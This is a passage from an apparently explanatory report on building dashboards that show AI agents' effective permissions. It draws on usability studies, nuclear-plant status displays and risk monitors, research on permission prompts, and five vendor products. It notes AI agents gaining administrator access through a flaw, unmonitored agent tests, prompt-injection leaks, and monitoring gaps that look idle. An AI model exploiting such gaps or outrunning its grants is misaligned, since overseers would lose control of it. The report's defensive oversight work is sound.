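| Change permissions, simple | 89% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Change permissions, complex | 61% | 0% | 67% | 17% |
| Compare groups | 89% | 83% | 67% | 83% |
| Resolve a conflict, simple | 67% | 61% | 72% | 61% |
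| Resolve a conflict, complex | 89% | 0% | 100% | 6% |
| Memogate simulation | 100% | 94% | 94% | 78% |
| Test of which rule wins | 89% | 94% | 78% | 78% |

Across all 18 tasks, Grid users succeeded in 271 of 324 attempts (84%) and Windows users in 183 (56%). Grid users were also faster in nearly every comparison, with average times between 20 and 111 seconds, compared with 42 to 143 seconds for Windows users. In three comparisons, too few Windows users succeeded for their times to be useful.

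Nearly all of the improvement came from the complex tasks. The Grid made no real difference to simple changes, which almost everyone got right with either interface. It also didn't help people compare groups in the large set, where Windows users did somewhat better. The Grid is for checking who can open what, which is a different task from comparing two groups' membership.

### Was it the display or the rules?

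The Grid also changed how conflicts between rules were resolved. In the 2008 experiment, the most recent rule took precedence, so clicking Jana's square would have given her access regardless of her groups' rules. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from simpler rules rather than the display.

To separate the effect of the display from the effect of the rules, the 2009 study divided 54 students into three groups of 18. One group used the Grid with a new rule, under which a permission for one person overrides a permission for a group. The second used the Grid with the Windows rules, and the third used the ordinary Windows interface. The simulated file server had roughly 500 users and groups and 500 files and folders.

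| Task | Grid, new rule | Grid, Windows rules | Windows interface and rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles: join a group but keep his access | 56% | 6% | 0% |
| Kent: change groups and lose his old access | 50% | 88% | 78% |
| Lance: leave a group and lose access to a folder | 94% | 39% | 0% |
| Adria: leave a group but have the access other instructors have | 61% | 83% | 39% |
| Jana: gain access despite a group's denial | 89% | 11% | 44% |
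| Pablo: the same problem as Jana's | 72% | 22% | 39% |
| All six tasks | 70% | 42% | 33% |

Overall, the display accounts for about 8 percentage points of the improvement and the new rule for about 29. The last two columns matter more to someone monitoring permissions, though, because they differ only in the display.

In Lance's case, removing him from one group exposed a permission that he still had through another, so he could now read a file of grades. None of the 18 people using the Windows interface completed this task, but 7 of the 18 using the Grid with the same rules did, which shows that the display can help. In Adria's case, the Windows rules produced the right result as soon as she left the group. People using the Grid could see this, but many of those using the Windows interface still got the task wrong, perhaps because they made further, unnecessary changes.

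On Jana's task, the Grid with Windows rules did worse than the ordinary interface, with 2 successes compared with 8. Reeder and colleagues report that people clicked her red squares, but the squares stayed red because the group's denial still applied. With groups this small, the difference could be due to chance, but Pablo's task showed a difference in the same direction. A display of the combined result can therefore reveal a problem without helping anyone fix it. Each square also needs a link to the rule that decides it, so that the administrator can see that the fix involves the second group.

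The display doesn't guarantee that people notice a problem either. With the Grid and Windows rules, a single click would have ended Lance's access, yet 11 of 18 people failed the task. Most of them probably never checked the square. So after someone withdraws a permission, a dashboard should report any remaining access without waiting for the operator to look for it.

### Calculating what an agent can reach

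An agent acting for a user should be able to open only what the user can open, what the user has granted to the agent, and what the company's policy doesn't forbid. Let U be the set of folders the user can open, G the set granted to the agent and F the set that policy forbids to agents. The agent's effective permission is then

E = (U ∩ G) − F

Suppose a sales manager at the invented company can open 200 folders. The manager gives an agent that prepares quotes access to 50 of them, but policy forbids 5 of those because they hold staff salaries, so the agent can open 45.

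The calculation has to use the folders' names because the totals aren't enough. If the manager could no longer open 10 of the 50 granted folders, the intersection would contain 40 folders. The agent could then reach between 35 and 40 of them, depending on how many of the forbidden folders were among the 10.

Policy comes last so that no individual grant can override it. Under the rule that helped Jana, a personal permission would override a company-wide ban. That rule was a problem in Kent's task. He had been demoted from teaching assistant to student, but half the people using the rule didn't correctly end his old access. For agents, it is safer to let denials override grants and have the dashboard show which denial blocks a request.

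Suppose an engineer who is moving old files connects the agent to the file server for one day through a service account, which is an account for software. The account can open 1,000 folders, including all of the manager's 200. The file server checks only the rights of the account that logs in, not the manager's rights, the manager's grant or the ban on agents. The agent can now open all 1,000 folders, but a dashboard that uses the formula still shows 45.

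The dashboard therefore has to list every account and credential the agent can use, calculate what each one can reach, and combine the results. If S is the service account's reach, the agent's full reach is E ∪ S. The company could also enforce the ban on the service account, but this would only reduce the 1,000 folders to 995 and protect nothing except the salaries. The display should show both numbers and explain the difference, as in "45 through the manager, 1,000 through the service account until 18:00".

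A calculation like this still depends on a complete list of credentials and on software that works as intended. It would have missed the administrator access that OpenAI's agents gained through an unknown flaw. A company can catch some of these errors by putting a harmless test file outside the 45 folders and regularly trying to open it with the agent's credentials. If the file opens, the displayed number is wrong.

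### When a grant expires

If a temporary grant runs from 09:00 to 17:00, the dashboard should include it in G only between those times. But the agent's access may outlast the grant, because many systems give a program a token when it logs in and accept that token until it expires. If the agent gets a one-hour token at 16:50 and the file server doesn't check the grant again, the agent can keep reading files until 17:50, even though the operator sees "expires 17:00". The dashboard should show the latest time access could end, or the company should cancel the tokens when the grant ends.

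A list of current grants can also hide renewals. A one-day grant renewed 30 times looks temporary but has lasted a month. Showing the first start date and the number of renewals would make this obvious.

The dashboard can calculate future permissions from expiry times. At 14:00 on the Thursday of the recall, it could have shown that the support assistant's two temporary changes would overlap until 10:00 on Friday. It could also have warned the accounts team about this while they were still filling in the request.

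Expiry matters most where people can't easily revoke a permission. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) surveys 21 papers and open-source systems and finds that few let users edit or revoke permissions they have already given, though most of the five commercial agents it examines do.

### What permission prompts leave out

Many agents ask a person for permission as they work. A prompt might show one command and offer the choices "approve", "reject" and "don't ask again". It doesn't show what the agent may already do without asking, so the user can't see how this action would combine with existing permissions. Choosing "don't ask again" also makes later prompts rarer, so a lack of prompts could mean that the agent is doing very little or that it has permission to do almost anything.

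Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of the company's coding agent had written a standing rule that allows some commands without a prompt. Five per cent allow any command, and another 43% have rules that allow everything run through a programming language such as Python. The second kind of rule looks narrow on a list, but a Python program can also delete files or send data, so Anthropic treats the two kinds as essentially equivalent. A quarter of interactive sessions start with all prompts turned off.

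The same settings file can produce different effective permissions in different modes. In auto mode, where a model reviews the agent's actions, Claude Code ignores these broad rules. They apply again when the user switches to another mode, although nobody has edited the file. A dashboard that displayed only the file would not show this change.

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's prompts. Most prompts probably concern routine commands, so this figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands provides stronger evidence. Testers refused 13.6% of these commands overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. People seem more careful with larger decisions, since they reject 39% of Claude Code's proposed plans. Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that its automatic review works better. The testers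 also weren't working on their own projects, so people with more to lose might refuse more often.

People were much more alert in a different experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without professional software experience supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent's 18 actions included 7 that went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, a second relied on a model's review, and a third wrote standing rules in advance. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

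The standing rules gave the weakest protection. The third group blocked about 40% of the excessive actions, 20 percentage points fewer than the group that approved each action and 14.5 fewer than the model. This was because people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to answer a prompt for most decisions. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133 by hand. The rules reduced prompts from 18 to about 11, but they didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent writing them.

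The people who approved each action blocked about 60% of the excessive ones, far more than Anthropic's testers did. These participants had just practised judging similar actions and saw only 18 prompts, 39% of which involved an excessive action. In ordinary work, such actions are much rarer and people see many more prompts, so Anthropic's lower figure is probably closer to what a company should expect. Neither experiment tested a display of the agent's overall permissions.

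Professional users also report that much of an agent's activity is hard to see. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Participants understood agents mainly through what they could inspect, such as logs and changed files, and were less sure how agents used data out of view. Their responses to permission prompts depended on the action's risk and scope, whether the action fitted the task, and where the agent was running. If a prompt shows only a command, the user has to remember the task and where the agent is running.

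Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue. This is a problem for systems that learn from users' decisions. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), for example, studies how people make these choices so that software can make them automatically. A system that learned from tired users who approve nearly everything would grant standing permissions based on their inattention. A dashboard could guard against this by marking which permissions someone chose deliberately and which the system inferred.

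### From file servers to thousands of grants

Jana's administrators failed because of a difficulty that applies equally to agents' permissions. Like file permissions, these involve groups, inherited rights and denials, and people have to combine the rules in their heads if the display doesn't do it for them. Size alone isn't a reason to dismiss the experiments either, since a grid of 500 users and groups by 500 files and folders has 250,000 squares, more than many deployments of agents would need.

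A bigger difference is how fast permissions change. The file permissions changed only when the participant changed them. Suppose instead that a company runs 100 agents, each of which receives 20 grants an hour that last 15 minutes each. About 500 grants are then in force at any moment (2,000 an hour × 0.25 hours). Each grant changes the display when it starts and again when it ends, which makes 4,000 changes an hour, or about 67 a minute. Many tasks in the Grid experiment took about a minute, so dozens of squares might change while an operator reads such a grid.

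A permissions display for AI agents would have to group routine grants and highlight exceptions, such as an agent that can reach more than its task requires. If the display collapses 100 agents into one square, the square should show the widest access that any of them has, because showing what most of them can do would hide the one agent with a service account. The operator also needs to be able to freeze the display at a chosen time, or the evidence may expire during the investigation.

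The participants also differ from operators. In the 2009 study they were students with about ten minutes of training, so professionals might do better with either display. But real work is harder in ways the experiments left out. Reeder and colleagues note that they couldn't recreate cases in which an administrator has to remember why someone chose a setting weeks or months earlier. Each task also named the person whose access needed attention. The instructions for Lance's task, for example, told participants to make sure that he could not open any file in the folder. An operator watching 500 temporary grants would first have to work out which agent to check.

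## How nuclear plants display equipment out of service

Nuclear plant crews have a problem similar to watching 500 temporary grants, though theirs changes more slowly. Pumps, valves and generators regularly go out of service for tests and repairs. Each outage has a good reason, but operators have to know what is out and whether the combination is dangerous. US regulators have had guidance on displaying out-of-service equipment since 1973, and plants must also assess the risk before maintenance starts. The nuclear industry has probably done both for longer than any other.

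### The closed valves at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The steam generators carry heat away from the reactor, so emergency pumps started automatically to replace the lost water. Fourteen seconds into the accident, an operator noticed that these pumps were running, but a closed valve on each of the two emergency lines blocked the water. Staff had closed the valves for a test two days earlier and may never have reopened them. The plant's licence did not allow it to run with those valves closed.

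Two lights in the control room showed that the valves were closed. A yellow maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why the operator missed the other. The crew noticed the closed valves and opened them eight minutes into the accident. Until then, the operators knew that the pumps were running but had not combined that information with the position of the valves.

Those eight minutes added to the confusion but had little effect on the outcome. A relief valve did far more harm. It opened correctly to release pressure, but then stuck open and drained cooling water from the reactor for 2 hours and 22 minutes. The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that the valve's light showed only that the control system had signaled the valve to close. The operators trusted the light and did not heed other signs that the valve was open.

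At Three Mile Island, a good display of equipment out of service would have revealed the closed feedwater valves but not the stuck relief valve, which nobody had taken out of service. The operators needed a sensor on the relief valve itself to detect that problem. A dashboard for AI agents can also show the wrong state if it marks a permission as revoked as soon as someone requests the revocation, while the agent still holds a working token.

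The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US plants, told them in a 1979 bulletin to verify that their emergency feedwater valves were open and to review the positions of all safety-related valves. The NRC's *Information Systems Important to Safety* (2016) lists later rules that require control rooms to show the actual position of relief valves, the flow of emergency feedwater, and any safety equipment that is bypassed or inoperable.

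### What the display must show automatically

The NRC's predecessor issued guidance on bypassed equipment, Regulatory Guide 1.47, in May 1973, before the accident, according to the NRC's *Resolution of Generic Safety Issues*. A bypass deliberately blocks a safety function, for example so that technicians can test a pump without it starting by itself. *The Design Of A Bypassed And Inoperable Status Monitoring System* (Bagchi, Gupta and Mandava, 1985) explains that the bypass display must cover the protection system, the systems that support it and the equipment it controls.

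*Bypassed and Inoperable Status Indication for Nuclear Power Plant Safety Systems* (Schwencer, 1984) applied the guide to River Bend, a Louisiana plant then under review for a licence. Each safety system had a warning light in the control room, with a block of smaller lights beneath it for its parts. The problem was with supporting systems. If staff bypassed part of the standby water supply, the water supply's warning came on, but the warnings for the diesel generator and emergency cooling pumps, which depend on that water, did not.

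Schwencer wanted the display to mark every affected safety system. Under the definition in the letter, a system is operable only if everything it depends on also works, including its controls, power, cooling and lubrication. That way, operators would not have to trace these dependencies in their heads during an emergency.

River Bend's owner replied that the diesel generator might still run on the ordinary water supply. The regulator agreed that this differed from a complete loss and accepted a separate "degraded" status. But the display had to show that status continuously, because the plant's accident analysis assumed that outside electricity was unavailable and did not rely on the ordinary water supply.

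The guide calls for automatic indication of bypasses that staff expect more than once a year, including those for routine tests. Where automation is impractical, an operator may set the warning by hand, and staff may need to test the system before returning it to service.

Manual tags, logs and status boards were not enough for routine use. Schwencer calls manual systems "very susceptible to human errors". For several years, staff mistakes had disabled safety systems too often, even though plants had to have independent checks of equipment status. Staff took the wrong equipment out of service or returned systems to service before they worked. The causes included poor procedures, failure to follow them, and supervisors and operators losing track of equipment.

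River Bend's owner offered to use spare lights, which operators would switch on by hand, to show the degraded status. The regulator objected that this would leave the same opportunities for error and give operators another procedure to follow. Automatic lights would remove both problems without extensive rewiring.

A study by Pacific Northwest Laboratory supported this position. Its article *Safety system status monitoring* reports shortcomings even in some displays and procedures that plants had introduced to meet the guidance. The laboratory's criteria, which Schwencer attached to the letter, require a way to look up which components a system needs and which systems a component serves. Operators should be able to see what removing a component would do before anyone removes it. The criteria also cover components without sensors, which someone has to check in person.

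These criteria also apply to the invented company's dashboard. When the support manager turns off the approval queue, the main page should show that the support assistant can now send email without approval. A small "queue off" light on the email page is not enough.

Even so, the NRC's *Task I.D* ended with no new requirement for 71 reactors that were not committed to the guide. Analysts put the cost of a display at $644,500 per reactor and assumed that it would reduce operator errors by about 2%. They estimated the resulting fall in the frequency of core melts at 8.7 in 10 million per year for one reactor type and 3.9 in 10 million for the other. Over the reactors' remaining lives, that gives about a 1 in 700 chance of preventing a single core melt, for a total cost of $48.6 million. (The sum is 47 reactors × 28 years × 8.7 in 10 million, plus 24 reactors × 25 years × 3.9 in 10 million.)

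The 2% was a guess, and the NRC warned that the real effect could be very different. The decision is therefore weak evidence against such displays, but nobody had measured their benefit. The NRC issued a revised version of the guide in 2010 (*Notice of Issuance of Regulatory Guide*, 2010) and found no need for further changes in 2015 (*Regulatory Guide Periodic Review*).

### Calculating the risk of a combination

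Two warning lights show a crew that two systems are out of service, but not how much worse it is to lose both at once. A configuration risk monitor is software that calculates this from a model of the plant.

The rule behind these calculations became stricter after inspectors found that plants had carried out preventive maintenance in a substantial number of equipment configurations without assessing their safety (NRC, 1997). Some of these configurations had significantly increased the risk. At the time, the regulation's wording was only that plants "should" make such assessments. NRC (1998) describes the plan to change this to "shall" and to cover both the plant's present condition and the one expected during the work.

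The NRC amended the regulation 10 CFR 50.65 on 19 July 1999. Paragraph (a)(4) now requires plants to "assess and manage the increase in risk" before they begin maintenance, as the NRC's *Assessing and Managing Risk Before Maintenance Activities at Nuclear Power Plants* explains. *10 CFR 53.715* (2026) includes the same duty in a newer set of nuclear regulations.

The NRC's *Maintenance Risk Assessment and Risk Management Significance Determination Process* (2026), a manual for inspectors, gives the formula for the added risk:

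Added risk = (F − F₀) × t / 8,760

F is the core damage frequency in the current configuration, the expected number of times a year that the reactor core would be seriously damaged if that configuration lasted. F₀ is the frequency with all the modelled equipment available, and t is the duration in hours. There are 8,760 hours in a year.

In this invented example, a plant has two emergency pumps, A and B, and either one is enough to cool the reactor.

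| Configuration | Core damage frequency per year | Added risk in one day | Time to add 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pumps available | 2 in 100,000 | None | Never |
| Pump A out | 4 in 100,000 | 0.055 in a million | 18 days |
| Pump B out | 5 in 100,000 | 0.082 in a million | 12 days |
| Both pumps out | 100 in 100,000 | 2.7 in a million | 9 hours |

If the plant repairs pump A on Monday and pump B on Tuesday, the two days together add about 0.14 in a million to the risk. If it takes both out of service on Monday, that day adds about 2.7 in a million, about 20 times as much.

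A simple model explains the jump. Suppose an emergency that requires a pump happens about 98 times in 100,000 years. Pump A fails 3.1% of the time when needed and pump B fails 2.1% of the time, independently of each other. Other causes damage the core 1.94 times in 100,000 years. With both pumps available, an emergency causes damage only if both fail, which adds 0.06 to the 1.94. With pump A out, damage occurs whenever pump B fails, which adds about 2.1. With both out, every emergency causes damage, which adds about 98.

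If each pump is out for 24 hours and the two repairs overlap for only two hours, the total added risk is 0.35 in a million, compared with 0.14 in a million for separate repairs. Nearly two-thirds of the higher figure comes from the two hours when both pumps are out.

The NRC measures added risk against a baseline of a plant with nothing out for maintenance. An average year already includes some equipment being out. If the average were 3 in 100,000, using it as the baseline would make the added risk from losing pump A look half as large. A company would similarly understate added risk if it measured its AI agents against their usual permissions.

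### From a number to an action

Plants commonly show the results as green, yellow, orange or red, but the boundaries between colors vary. The industry guideline that the NRC endorses specifies responses according to the added risk.

| Added risk from the work | Response |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in a million | Normal work controls |
| From 1 to 10 in a million | Extra precautions |
| More than 10 in a million | The plant should not enter this state voluntarily |

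Precautions include working around the clock to shorten the job, installing backup equipment and making sure staff know about the risk. Plants can prohibit work in the highest risk band or allow it under strict conditions, which typically include written permission from the plant manager.

In the example, having both pumps out for a day requires extra precautions. After 89 hours, the added risk would exceed 10 in a million. Operators can use these time limits more easily than a probability alone because the limits show how long the repair can take.

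However, the total can make a brief but dangerous state look harmless. When both pumps are out for an hour, the core damage frequency is 50 times the baseline during that hour, but the total rises by only 0.11 in a million, well below the first threshold. A monitor should therefore show both the current rate and the expected total. Showing both matters even more for an AI agent, which could leak every customer's record in one email.

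### Missing and stale entries

Suppose pump B is out of service but nobody has entered this in the monitor. When a planner enters a one-day repair to pump A, the monitor shows an added risk of 0.055 in a million and allows normal work. The true added risk is 2.7 in a million, about 49 times as high. Staff can then follow the procedure correctly and still leave the reactor without either pump.

The NRC grades such mistakes by the difference between the true risk and the plant's estimate. Here the difference is about 2.6 in a million, which would normally count as a "white" finding, the second mildest of four grades, if the plant had taken no precautions. The NRC's colours rate the plant's mistake and are separate from the colours on the plant's monitor.

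The manual describes other ways to underestimate the risk. Staff may make no assessment, leave out equipment, or fail to update the assessment when conditions change. They may overlook work that tends to trigger an emergency, such as a test that could shut down the reactor. Some tools cannot represent the effect of such work, and others no longer match the plant's main risk model.

Stale entries can also make the risk look too high. If pump B is back in service but the monitor still lists it as out, a repair to pump A triggers a false warning. Planners who see enough false warnings could start to ignore real ones.

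Urgent repairs make it harder to keep the entries current, so the NRC's *Maintenance Risk Assessments and Emergent Work Control* (2000) includes unplanned work in the jobs that inspectors sample. The NRC also tells plants not to delay restoring equipment while they recalculate the risk. If the crew finishes the repair first, the plant can skip updating the monitor. The invented company should likewise turn its approval queue back on before recalculating the risk.

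After Three Mile Island, the NRC also required a safety parameter display, which collects a plant's most important readings in one place. The agency found that a large percentage of the designs at 57 reactor units did not meet its requirements.

Most of this evidence comes from inspections and design reviews. It shows that plants skipped assessments and installed inadequate displays, but it doesn't measure how often a risk monitor improves planners' decisions. Control-room experiments are better suited to testing how a display affects people, though they usually study operators during an emergency rather than planners scheduling repairs.

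### What an AI deployment cannot copy

Nuclear plants have detailed models of how equipment failures lead to damage and records of how often similar equipment has failed, but AI deployments have nothing comparable.

To calculate the risk of the combined state on the Thursday of the recall, the invented company would need to estimate how often strangers send hostile messages, how often the assistant obeys them, and how often the remaining defences fail, then multiply the three numbers. If each estimate could be 10 times too high or too low, the result could be off by a factor of 1,000 in either direction. The two thresholds for nuclear maintenance are only a factor of 10 apart, so the company couldn't tell which band it was in.

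Better records would help, but they would not make attacks as predictable as equipment failures. Taking pump A out of service doesn't normally make emergencies more frequent, but if an attacker discovers that nobody is approving the assistant's emails, more hostile messages are likely to follow. Attackers also adapt to defences, and a new model may respond differently to an attack that the company has already tested.

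Agents' permissions also change much more often than the status of equipment at a plant. Plants can plan most maintenance in advance, and a person can check each job. In the earlier example of 100 agents with temporary grants, permissions change about 67 times a minute. A program would have to assess each change before it took effect, and people would review only the serious cases.

The nuclear practices that don't depend on probabilities transfer better to AI dashboards. A dashboard can automatically read the actual state of a safeguard, trace its effect on other systems, and require a test before the system returns to service. Such a test could have been the restart check that OpenAI lacked in July 2026.

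A "degraded" label would also suit evaluations like OpenAI's, because they could run without chain-of-thought monitors, just as River Bend's generator might run without its safety-grade water supply.

### A table of forbidden combinations

A company could do without the probabilities and write a ranked table of combinations instead. The nuclear rule itself allows this kind of approach, since the NRC says plants may assess risk qualitatively, quantitatively or with a mixture of both. For the invented company, the table could begin like this:

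| Combination | Possible harm | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Email approval is off, and the assistant can open every customer record | One email could contain the whole customer table | Refuse the second change |
| The reminder agent can read customer records and notes from outside sources, and can send email | Hidden instructions in the notes could cause a leak | Require a person to approve each email |
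| Email approval is off, and alerts do not reach a person | The assistant could leak one record at a time without anyone noticing | Turn approval back on within 25 minutes |

The first row would have prevented the combined state on the Thursday. At 14:00 the accounts team would have learned that it could not widen the assistant's access until email approval was back on. Neither team would have needed to estimate how likely an attack was.

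The 25 minutes in the last row comes from the company's exposure limit. At six emails a minute, with one record in each, the assistant could expose 150 records in that time. This calculation uses the maximum possible harm rather than the chance of an attack, so the company can measure most of the inputs.

The table should describe effective permissions, so that the first row still applies if the assistant gets its wider access through a group or a second account. If a pair of conditions is dangerous, the rule should still apply when other conditions are present, unless someone has shown that one of them prevents the harm.

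A ranked table still involves judgement about likelihood, because someone who ranks one combination above another has usually considered both how bad the harm would be and how easily it could happen. Writing down the reasons makes this judgement easier to challenge but doesn't remove the uncertainty. Unlike the nuclear formula, the table also can't add up many small risks. If a team turns off email approval for 20 minutes ten times a week, each period may stay within the time limit while the total exposure keeps growing. The company would need a separate weekly limit on the total.

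Like a hazard analysis, the table covers only what someone has thought of. A probability model has the same limitation, because it includes only the equipment and dependencies its designers put in. A search of data flows can find more candidates for the table.

For a company starting now, the table is the better choice. It can give an immediate reason to refuse a dangerous change, whereas a precise-looking risk score would rest mostly on guesses. The table also needs a procedure for exceptions, because a manager may want to ignore it during a flood of recall messages. As with the highest band of nuclear risk, a named senior person should have to approve the exception in writing, with extra precautions and an end time.

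## What current dashboards for AI agents show

To enforce a table of forbidden combinations, a program must be able to read every condition in the table, such as whether email approval is off. Several companies now sell dashboards for AI agents, and their documentation shows which conditions the dashboards cover. Most of the five products compared here show what agents have done in more detail than what agents could do. No vendor documents a warning for conditions that are dangerous only in combination.

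### Five products compared

GitLab, a platform where companies store and review code, has an AI Governance Dashboard for coding agents, still in beta. GitLab says it lists which agents ran, who used them and which projects they touched, along with each agent's sessions and tools. *AI Agents Dashboards*, from the error-tracking company Sentry, describes charts of runs, model calls, tool calls, errors and costs, from which an operator can open the trace of a run.

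The graph in Redpanda's *Visualize Your Agent Network* connects agents to the models, tool servers and tools they used. AI Control Tower, from the business software company ServiceNow, maps agents, workflows and tools. It also charts agents with administrator-level rights and agents idle for more than 90 days, according to ServiceNow's *Security & privacy tab in AI Control Tower* (2025). In January 2026, the security company Palo Alto Networks added a list of each agent's connected tools to its product. The product already showed each agent's users, applications and knowledge bases, according to the company's *Visibility into Connected Agent Tools in SaaS Agent Security*.

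In this table, "not shown" means the documentation rules a feature out. "Not documented" means the vendor's pages don't mention it, so the product may still have it.

| Product | Dependencies | Effective permissions | Temporary changes and expiry | Hazardous combinations | Monitoring coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | Partly: tools, servers and projects that sessions used | Partly: rules for each tool, on a separate page | Partly: a log of rule changes; expiry not documented | Not documented | Partly: a command that tests the setup |
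| ServiceNow | Shown: agents, workflows and tools | Partly: agents with administrator-level rights | Partly: daily number of privileged agents; expiry not documented | Not documented | Not shown: tool traffic that bypasses its gateway |
| Redpanda | Partly: connections used in the chosen period; unused ones not shown | Not documented, apart from refused calls | Partly: failures caused by expired credentials | Not documented | Partly: marks resources with no recorded data |
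| Palo Alto Networks | Shown: connected tools, users, applications and knowledge bases | Partly: tools an agent can call and data it can reach for a user | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented |
| Sentry | Partly: agents and tools that called one another in a run | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented |

Redpanda's guide describes its view in enough detail to list the keyboard shortcuts, so a permissions panel would probably appear in the guide if the view had one. Palo Alto Networks' page is a one-paragraph release note, so the lack of any mention there is much weaker evidence. ServiceNow's page dates from July 2025, and the product may have gained features since then.

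On the Thursday of the recall, most of these displays would probably look the same at 13:59 and 14:01. The support assistant gets no new tools when the approval queue is turned off and more customer records are opened to it, so a list or map of tools wouldn't change. Its runs would still succeed, so the error charts would stay flat. ServiceNow's chart of privileged agents would change only if the wider access came with administrator-level rights.

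GitLab comes closest to recording one of the two changes, turning off the approval queue, although only for coding agents. According to GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, administrators can set each tool to "Always Allow", "Always Ask" or "Always Deny". By default, tools that only read information run without asking, while those that write or delete need approval. GitLab logs changes to these rules, so there would be an entry if someone switched an email tool from "Always Ask" to "Always Allow", which would be similar to turning off the queue. Someone would still have to connect that entry with the wider access to customer records.

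The permission warnings in ServiceNow's map and Redpanda's graph mostly concern too little access. ServiceNow's map puts a warning icon on an agent that may be unable to finish its work. Redpanda's graph flags tool servers that refused calls or whose credentials have expired. These warnings help keep agents running, but an agent with too much access wouldn't trigger them, and giving an agent more access could clear a warning.

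ServiceNow also gives a company one security score, the average across its listed AI assets. If 49 agents scored 100 and one scored 0, the average would be 98. Staff can mute an asset, for instance when fixing the problem would be risky. This excludes the asset from the score, so the score improves even though the danger remains. ServiceNow warns customers not to rely on the score alone.

### Where the data comes from

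Sentry and Redpanda build their displays from traces, which are records of activity. Each timed step in a trace is a *span*, and spans can be nested. One outer span covers the support assistant's whole run and contains spans for its model calls and tool calls. If the assistant hands part of the work to another agent, that agent's spans can be nested there too, which lets a dashboard reconstruct which agent called which tool.

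Different products can read the same spans only if they use the same names for things. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI supply common names, but they are unfinished. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 so that they could develop independently, and that the repository still had no official release on 21 August. On 4 December, Holloran (2026) wrote in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* that everything there was still labelled "Development", which means that names can change.

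OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions for generative AI have changed often. Greptime (2026) lists changes in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the field that identifies a model's provider. A dashboard that searched only for the old name would find nothing in new records, and its chart could drop to zero while the agents were still running.

Metrics with similar names can also measure different things. Holloran points out that OpenAI's count of input tokens, the pieces of text a model reads, includes tokens stored from an earlier call, while Anthropic's main count leaves them out. If a call reads 10,000 tokens and 9,000 of them come from storage, a dashboard that copied each company's number would show 10,000 for OpenAI and 1,000 for Anthropic. The conventions require the total, so someone has to add up Anthropic's separate counts first.

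To record what an agent does, developers also have to connect the conventions to each framework (the software that runs an agent's loop) and maintain the connection as the framework changes. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes a test of whether AI agents can do much of this work while engineers review their plans and code.

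Permissions and settings come from other systems. An identity system holds accounts and group memberships, a configuration store holds current settings, and a change log records edits to them. Some products attach part of this information to the trace. Snowflake's *Full-Stack Agent Tracing with Cortex AI Gateway* describes a gateway, a program that calls pass through on their way to a model or tool. The gateway records the identity behind each tool call and whether a policy denied the call. These records help explain past activity, but they don't list the calls the identity could make next.

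Combining these sources can introduce errors. According to GitLab's *Audit AI events*, GitLab normally records a service account as the author of an agent's action and names the person who started the session in a separate field. If the session uses the person's own token, GitLab records the person as the author and omits the separate field. An investigator who searched only the author field for a developer's name would therefore miss most of the agent sessions that the developer started.

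Configured permissions can also differ from those in effect. GitLab acknowledges in a list of known issues that its tool rules do not affect agents running in its automated build and test jobs, where the job's own permissions apply instead. The settings page could therefore show "Always Deny" for a tool that such an agent can use.

### Questions that traces cannot answer

Holloran explains that OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out prompts, responses and the details of tool calls unless a company chooses to record them, because they may contain personal data and take up a lot of space. With these default settings, the trace in this reference's opening example would show that the assistant had used its email tool, but not what it had sent or to whom. The activity display therefore couldn't show whether the assistant had emailed a payment history to an outside address, as the example assumed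 it could.

Other questions remain even if a company records everything the agent reads and writes.

| Question on the Thursday | Can a trace answer it? | What else the dashboard needs |
|---|---|---|
| Did the assistant use its email tool this afternoon? | Yes, if recording works | Nothing |
| Did any email contain a payment history? | Only if the trace includes content | Nothing |
| Could the assistant email out the whole customer table now? | No | Current permissions and settings |
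| When will the approval queue come back on? | No | The end time of the change |
| Is the queue's current setting the approved one? | No | An approved baseline |
| Is another agent running without a monitor? | No | A list from the platform that starts agents |

The conventions weren't designed for the last four. In OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, the fields for creating an agent cover its name, version, model and instructions, but not its access rights or when those rights expire. Greptime notes that version 1.38 added tool definitions, so a trace can describe tools as well as record calls to them. But a tool for opening customer records would have the same description on Thursday morning and Thursday afternoon, although it could open far more records after 14:00.

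GitLab's records have a similar gap. The 11 event types in GitLab's *Stream AI audit events to external destinations (Beta)* cover sessions, model calls, tool calls, and what users typed and saw, but none records when a permission grant starts or ends. GitLab's *How to govern agentic AI, MCPs, and AI code assistants* (2026) identifies two questions for companies: what an agent is allowed to do, and how to prove what it did. The events mainly help answer the second question.

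### Gaps that look like quiet

GitLab claims in its announcement that its audit trail records every agent action, but its documentation lists three exceptions. Event storage is off by default, so an administrator has to turn it on. Companies that run their own gateway must set it to forward events, or the dashboard receives none. For some automated tasks, the audit trail keeps only details such as timing and tool names, without the text of prompts or responses.

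If a gateway doesn't forward events, an empty dashboard could look as if the agents had been idle, as it would have during OpenAI's unmonitored tests in July. Redpanda handles missing data better. When a tool or agent has no traffic in the chosen period, the graph marks it as having no recorded data, and when the system has no count of a server's failures, it displays "Failures not recorded" instead of zero. An operator still can't tell from the graph whether an agent was idle or its recording was broken.

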